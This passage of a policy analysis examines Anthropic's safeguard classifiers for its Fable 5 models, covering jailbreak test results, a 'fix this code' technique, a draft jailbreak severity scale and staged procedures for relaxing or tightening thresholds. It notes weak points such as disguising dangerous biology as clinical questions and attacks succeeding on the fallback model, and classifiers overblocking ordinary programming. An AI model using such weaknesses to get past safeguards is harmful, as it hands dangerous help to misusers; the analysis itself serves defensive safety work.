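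| 7 August | Biology update | Policy, classifier and safety margin | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Policy on finding vulnerabilities, cyber classifier | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Unclear from the reported figure | 55% fewer blocks in early tests |

Before June, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it made the change because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of Fable 5's class beat specialized protein software at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

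That result suggests that a missed detection could do serious harm, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier works. The evidence Anthropic published on the classifiers at launch was mostly about cybersecurity. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and one partner got no help from single harmful requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. The announcement gave no recall figure for biology and no false positive rate for any subject.

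The technique that led to the export controls seems to have been a simple request to "fix this code", according to the security expert Katie Moussouris, whose account Willison (2026) relays in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Programmers routinely make the same request, so a classifier that blocks it will almost inevitably interfere with ordinary debugging.

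Anthropic acknowledged this drawback on 30 June, when it announced the model's return, but didn't say how large it was. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model scored about 10 points lower on an outside benchmark, Apex Sway, than it had in June. Scores fell most on tasks that involved monitoring running software. According to paddo, outside testers worked out within a day that the model itself was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The lower score is consistent with a classifier that had become stricter about normal engineering, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate.

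Apart from the 99% for that one technique, Anthropic gave no figures showing whether the new classifier caught more attacks than the old one. It did report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

In the August update, Anthropic rewrote its policy to allow everyday health questions, clinical tasks and classroom biology, then retrained the classifier on the new rules. Its diagram of the update also shows a smaller safety margin. Because these changes came together, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from each. On recall, Anthropic wrote only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

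The loss of protection may be small because the original classifier blocked nearly all biology, so Anthropic could unblock many questions about blood tests and homework without allowing anything dangerous. But attackers can disguise a dangerous question as a clinical or classroom one, so they would try the newly allowed areas first. The post mentions that experts commented on the rules, but it doesn't mention any outside attempt to break the retrained classifier.

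Anthropic also replaced the fallback model for biology between June and August, from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. A flagged user now loses less, whether that user is a scientist flagged by mistake or a wrongdoer flagged correctly. This relaxes the safeguards in a way that counting blocks would not show.

### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra

In July, Anthropic wanted to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find. The policy that came with Fable 5.1 in September instead allows vulnerability searches in source code and blocks them in compiled programs. This rule should be easier to enforce, because a classifier can usually detect whether a user has supplied source code or a compiled program but can't reliably determine what other models could find.

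Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Opus 5 would have default cyber safeguards similar to Fable 5's because its abilities sometimes approached those of Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, and it later gave Fable 5.1 the same permission. Anthropic's tests of the models without safeguards help explain why it could do so for Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1.

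| Model | Trials that found a flaw in open-source software | Targets with the top exploit score | Firefox trials with a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

The newest model was no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws but much better at exploiting them. Allowing users to search for flaws while blocking attempts to exploit them therefore gives attackers little that they couldn't already get from Opus 5. The evidence is limited because the test counted any crash caused by a memory error as a find, so a model that found subtler or more valuable flaws would not have scored higher.

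This step also has the best published evidence on missed misuse. Anthropic ran its automated attacker against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the same revised set of tasks and found them about equally robust. The system card mentions "a wider safety margin" without specifying what it is wider than. Anthropic may have meant wider than Opus 5's, since Fable 5.1 blocks more than Opus 5 but less than Fable 5. The biology safeguards stayed the same.

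Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next models in November, shows that flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The 55% fall in blocks that Pogorelec reported could have come from a better classifier, a looser threshold or a narrower policy.

The model behind the safeguards had meanwhile become more capable. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, and 85.1% on a protein-design test, up from 79.1%. Each missed detection could therefore do more harm than before, so recall would have to rise just to keep the total risk the same. Blocks may also now reduce performance less in some work. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to the safeguards. Fable 5.1's gap was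 5.1 points, but on a different test, so the two gaps don't establish a trend.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra with strict cyber safeguards. It relaxed them for vetted defenders through Daybreak and kept them for everyone else. The exploit tests described earlier measure how much the setting changes what users can do, but not how many legitimate requests the standard setting blocks or how many attacks it misses.

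### When to relax

By the cost rule, a company should stop blocking a group of requests if the false alarms it avoids are worth more than the extra misuse it lets through. Four tests cover the parts of that comparison:

- Recall holds up against new attacks.
- Wrongdoers could already get the blocked help elsewhere.
- Almost all the blocks that would disappear are on harmless requests.
- The company can restore the old safeguard quickly.

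How much each test matters depends on the change. If a retrained classifier has fewer false alarms and the same recall, the first test is almost enough to decide. Raising the threshold always risks losing some recall, so the company has to set an acceptable loss in advance and rely more on the other three tests. When the policy changes, the main question is whether the newly allowed help is dangerous, and the second test addresses that most directly.

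Testers need to write new attacks because engineers train classifiers on old ones. Suppose they write 300 and the retrained classifier catches 285, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 97%, so the test could miss a drop of two percentage points. Running the old classifier on the same attacks lets engineers examine each one that the old version caught and the new version missed. Some attacks should also target whatever the company plans to allow. After August's biology update, for example, testers would write dangerous questions disguised as clinical ones.

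Anthropic's investigation of the June report is a good example of how to run the second test. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, and all eight it named could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The comparison should also measure how reliably the other models succeed, since a model that finds a flaw in 1 attempt out of 50 is much less useful than one that finds it every time.

A company can pass this test too easily by citing its own products. Fable 5.1's permission to search source code looked harmless because Opus 5 had the same permission, but Anthropic had chosen to grant both. If every company treats the loosest available model as the baseline, safeguards can only get weaker. Open-weight models are a fairer baseline because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them.

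The third test depends on the share of harmful requests among the flags that relaxing the threshold would remove. In the earlier example, about 98% of a good classifier's flags are false, so finding that most flags are harmless is weak evidence for relaxing. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the share of harmful requests among the removed flags must be below about 1 in 1,000. Reviewers can be 95% confident of this if they examine 3,000 of those flags, chosen at random, and find none harmful. If they find one, they need to examine about 4,750 in total without finding a second. For biology, where a miss might be a million times as bad, they would need to examine about 3 million, so the third test can't justify relaxing thresholds for the most dangerous categories.

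A fast rollback limits how many harmful answers get out, but it can't take back those that people have already received. If a looser threshold lets through 5 more harmful requests a day, 10 will get through if the company notices in two days, and 150 if it takes a month. In cybersecurity, defenders can sometimes repair the damage with a patch, but there may be no equivalent for a dangerous biological method. The company should keep the old classifier ready to run, because switching back to a stored version could take minutes. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June and July while Anthropic negotiated with the government and trained a new classifier.

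By these tests, the case for allowing source-code searches in September was fairly strong, because another model already offered similar help and Anthropic had tested both versions against the same attacker. The August update was probably also right for health and classroom questions, but the published evidence doesn't show that recall didn't fall.

### When to tighten, and Anthropic's severity scale

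A new jailbreak is the most common reason to tighten a classifier, but many jailbreaks are trivial. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results.

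| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models give the same help | The help significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

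If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced a severe new vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix will be available soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Companies should therefore review old restrictions regularly.

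Adding the scores can rank a jailbreak that barely helps an attacker above a much more dangerous one. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public, easy and broad jailbreak that barely helps an attacker scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret, difficult and narrow one that gives experts severe new capabilities scores 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. Assessors can raise the second score but can't lower the first, so a company using the scale may tighten its threshold too much against well-known jailbreaks of little value to attackers. Multiplying capability gain by the other scores would reduce the problem.

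The June technique shows why the zero rule matters. "Fix this code" would score highly for ease and discoverability, since anyone might type it. But by Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything the technique unlocked, so its score for capability gain should be zero or close to it. The government still imposed export controls, and Anthropic made its classifier stricter, which hurt ordinary programmers. If both sides had already agreed on the scale and the capability score, a much smaller response would have been easier to defend. But Anthropic benefits from low scores for its own products, so someone else should check them.

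For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A company could match its response to every level in a similar way:

| Level | First response |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Record it and leave the threshold alone |
| CJS-1 or CJS-2 | Add examples to the training data for the next classifier |
| CJS-3 | Lower the threshold for the affected category until a retrained classifier is ready |
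| CJS-4 | Block the affected category at once and warn the government and other developers |

Lowering a threshold to stop one technique is faster than retraining the classifier, but it also flags more unrelated content. Retraining can target the technique itself. A temporary reduction should therefore have an expiry date, after which someone has to justify keeping it, so that the classifier doesn't become a little stricter after each incident.

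A large jump in the model's capabilities, a fall in the classifier's recall on routine tests, or evidence of real misuse that it missed can also justify tightening a threshold before anyone reports a jailbreak. Anthropic blocked more biology on Fable 5 than on its predecessors because the model was much more capable. Biology would also need its own scale for jailbreak severity. A narrow jailbreak may be minor in cybersecurity, where an attack takes many steps, but disastrous in biology if it supplies the one step that a capable group can't do itself.

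Tightening the threshold on the strongest model can't stop harmful help from the fallback model, which answers the requests that get flagged. paddo points out that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack was on the fallback model. Lowering Fable 5.1's threshold in response would send even more requests to the model that was failing.

### Complaints, tired reviewers and the cost of waiting

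In June, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post loosely related to security. SC World also reports researcher Matt Suiche's claim that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Complaints like these can reveal a classifier's faults, but they can't show that it is too strict overall, because they don't count the attacks it stopped.

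If the classifier confuses secure coding with hacking, a higher threshold will let through some of the secure coding and possibly some of the hacking. Better training examples can reduce the false alarms on secure coding without letting hacking through. Anthropic did roughly this for biology when it spent several weeks rewriting the rules before retraining the classifier.

Reviewer fatigue is an even weaker reason to loosen an automatic block, because the block works whether or not anyone reads the flag. The company can instead send fewer flags to staff, add an automated check before human review, or hire more reviewers.

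The main objection is that redesign takes time, and people are worse off while they wait. A hospital may get a weaker answer about a patient, or a defender may leave open a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Moussouris gave this kind of reason when arguing that the June export controls harmed American cyber defence. Anthropic defended its broad blocks on similar grounds, saying that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed everyone's access to Fable 5 by weeks or months.

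The objection is sound, but the length of the wait doesn't by itself decide whether to relax the threshold in the meantime. Suppose a higher threshold would remove 2,500 false alarms a day that cost $10 each, and let through 1 more harmful request a day. Relaxing saves $25,000 a day, so it is worthwhile only if the average miss costs less than $25,000. This holds whether the redesign takes a week or a year, because the savings and the losses both accumulate daily.

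The cost of a false alarm should include lives lost to delay. If 1 in 100,000 wrongly blocked requests would have saved a life, and the company values a life at $10 million, the average false alarm costs $110 instead of $10. Relaxing the threshold is then worthwhile if the average miss costs less than $275,000. For routine security work, where attackers have other tools, a company could reasonably decide to relax the threshold at once. For professional virology, a single miss might lead to thousands of deaths, and even $110 per false alarm may not justify relaxing it.

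A long wait justifies spending more on the redesign. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the launch restrictions in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, still wanted Anthropic to reduce fallbacks from 5% of queries to 1% and then to 0.1%.

### A staged procedure for relaxing

Even a change that passes all four tests may go wrong in use, so a company should introduce it gradually. The plan below is for a hypothetical cyber classifier on the example service, which receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. The current version flags about 5,000 requests a day, and the proposed one would flag about 2,000.

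| Stage | What the company does | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, two weeks | Scores all traffic with both versions, but only the current one blocks | No harmful request among 3,000 sampled flags that would disappear |
| Outside test, two weeks | Gives independent testers equal time with each version | The new version breaks no more often, and no jailbreak is above CJS-2 |
| Limited release, four weeks | Uses the new version for 5% of established accounts | No rollback trigger reached |
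| Full release | Uses the new version for everyone and keeps the old one ready | Same triggers for at least three months |

The silent trial takes few resources and puts nobody at risk. It would produce about 42,000 flags that only the current version raises, which is more than enough for the sample. But attackers can't respond to a classifier that isn't blocking anything, so the outside test must follow the trial.

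In the limited release, the company should assign whole accounts to the new version. If it assigned individual requests at random, an attacker who repeated a request 20 times would have a 64% chance of reaching the looser version at least once. Excluding new accounts makes it harder for an attacker to reach that version by opening dozens of accounts. The company could start with verified users instead, but they differ too much from the public for the results to predict the effects of a full release.

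A small release also limits the damage. If the new version would miss 4 more harmful requests a day at full release, releasing it to 5% of traffic for four weeks adds about 6 misses instead of 112. But the test group sends only about 5 harmful requests a day, which is too few to measure recall. To measure it, the company can have its own staff send known harmful requests through ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the classifier stops.

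The company might roll back a release if the classifier catches fewer than 92% of 500 planted attacks in a week. If true recall is still 95%, chance alone will trigger a rollback in well under 1% of weeks. If recall has fallen to 90%, there is about a 92% chance of triggering one in the first week. Other triggers could be any jailbreak at CJS-3 or above, or a confirmed case of serious misuse that the old version would have blocked. The company should write the triggers down before the release, when nobody has a successful launch to protect, and give one named person the authority to roll back without a meeting.

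Stored conversations allow a slower check. A company that keeps them for 30 days, as Anthropic does for its most capable models, can rescan them with a classifier that uses more compute, or search them for a jailbreak that someone reports later. It has to do so promptly, because a jailbreak discovered in the sixth week may have been used only in the first, and those conversations would already have been deleted.

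Outside testers should receive both versions, the policy that applies to each, and permission to publish their results. Anthropic has already agreed to parts of this. In its 30 June post, it promised to give designated government partners early access to major new models and their safeguards, and it invites researchers to report cyber jailbreaks through a public programme. Extending early access to updates that change only the safeguards, such as August's, would let outsiders check whether a large fall in blocks came with a fall in recall.
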